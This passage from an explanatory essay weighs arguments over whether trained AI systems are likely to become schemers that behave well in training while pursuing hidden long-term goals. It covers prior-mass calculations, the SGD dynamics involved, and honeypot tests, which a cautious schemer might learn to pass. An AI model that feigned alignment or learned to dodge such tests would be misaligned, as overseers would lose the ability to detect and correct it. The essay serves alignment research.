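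They blame the **principle of indifference**, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the only two are "true" and "false", for example, every claim gets a probability of 50%. They also doubt that a trained system has a separate part that stores its goal. If a goal is just a pattern in behaviour, training doesn't select from a list of possible goals.

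The example refutes any argument that assigns equal probability to every function that fits the data. But a uniform prior over weight settings or strings of code makes some functions vastly more probable than others.

### Weighing schemers instead of counting them

In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free. For example, a program that takes its goal from whatever happens to be in memory has a shorter specification than one with a particular goal written in, and it covers a huge number of goals.

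This can be made precise with random strings of code. Suppose every capable program needs the same k bits for its model of the world and its planning. An aligned program needs another g bits to specify the trainers' goal. A schemer needs s bits for whatever makes it pursue a long-term goal by behaving well in training, and after that any goal will do. The prior masses are then 2^−(k+g) for aligned programs and 2^−(k+s) for schemers, so

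odds of a schemer to an aligned program = 2^(g − s)

With g = 30, schemers are 1,024 times as likely as aligned programs if s = 20, but aligned programs are 1,024 times as likely as schemers if s = 40. The odds change by a factor of about a million, even though in both cases a schemer could have any of about a billion 30-bit goals and an aligned program only one.

Hubinger describes the gap in similar terms, as the number of bits by which alignment is "underwater". He thinks a 10-bit gap might be easy to close and a 10,000-bit gap might require a fundamental change in how people train AI, but he doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, which in this simplified model is a gap of about 10 bits in the other direction. Refuting the counting argument doesn't establish such a gap, so they also need a claim about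 the prior.

They offer some evidence for one. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it is no longer in training. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. In the formula, both points imply a larger s. Byrnes answers that the dispute is about powerful systems, which by assumption can already plan and deceive. Those abilities then count towards k, which cancels.

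Nobody has measured g or s for a real network. Belrose and Pope warn that intuition is a poor guide, because a short description implies a high probability only in a language that assigns short descriptions to likely hypotheses. Experiments on simplicity bias used functions of a few bits, small images and short sequences, so they don't show how much prior mass a network assigns to a particular goal. The formula also assumes that goals occupy a separate part of the program, which is disputed.

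*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the difficulty. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord is drawn by choosing two random points on the circle, 1/2 if by choosing a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if by choosing a random midpoint. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how to draw the chord.

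In generate-and-check, the prior over weights determines the odds, so they are well defined even when nobody can calculate them. The paradox arises when someone replaces that prior with an even spread over goals. A reader of the 2026 essay objected that friendly systems would be a tiny share of the capable ones under almost any reasonable distribution, including random weights in an enormous network. The author compared this with evolution. Most possible genomes for an animal as clever as a mouse might produce no legs, yet natural selection produces legs easily. Selection can therefore turn a small share into a large one. But generate-and-check selects only by behaviour on the training data, so it can't raise the share of aligned systems relative to schemers that behave identically there.

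### Where gradient descent matters

Applying this to trained networks also requires assuming that SGD chooses between hypotheses that fit the data roughly as random sampling would. Hubinger considers two possibilities. Training may reach much the same solution whatever path it takes, or the path may matter, so that similar runs can reach very different solutions.

He cites Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with posterior sampling to support the first possibility. But his argument depends on the two methods also agreeing on unfamiliar inputs, and the experiments don't show whether they do, because most of the test images came from the same source as the training images.

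For the second, he cites the 100 BERT models. Their disagreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because independent draws from a posterior would also disagree if several functions had similar probability. Showing that the training path matters would require evidence that the runs differ more than posterior draws do, or that early events in training predict which function a run learns.

Hubinger has a separate argument for the case where the training path does matter, and it doesn't depend on prior mass. Early in training, a system picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal. Once the system understands the training process, SGD could either correct these substitutes gradually or turn one of them into a long-term goal, which would give the system a reason to do whatever the trainers want. Hubinger expects the second change to be smaller and to improve performance faster. This claim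 is about which changes SGD can make easily, and the sampling model can neither support nor refute it.

Researchers can sometimes change how a model generalises by changing its training data. In one experiment, an agent learned a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix this. Under generate-and-check, a rule that fails in 2% of episodes has about a 1 in 600 million chance of passing 1,000 episodes. The commenter takes the result as evidence that networks don't usually learn some bizarre rule that happens to fit the new episodes too. Byrnes replies that such simple agents can't scheme, so the experiment doesn't test the case he is worried about.

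The closest equivalent for a schemer is a **honeypot**, a test that makes it appear safe to misbehave. Adding honeypots to a generate-and-check learner's check would exclude every schemer that misbehaved on them, but would not change the relative odds of finding an aligned system or a schemer cautious enough to pass. SGD would instead modify the schemer it had caught. Hubinger expects this to make the system more cautious about when to misbehave, because that is a smaller change than replacing its goal.
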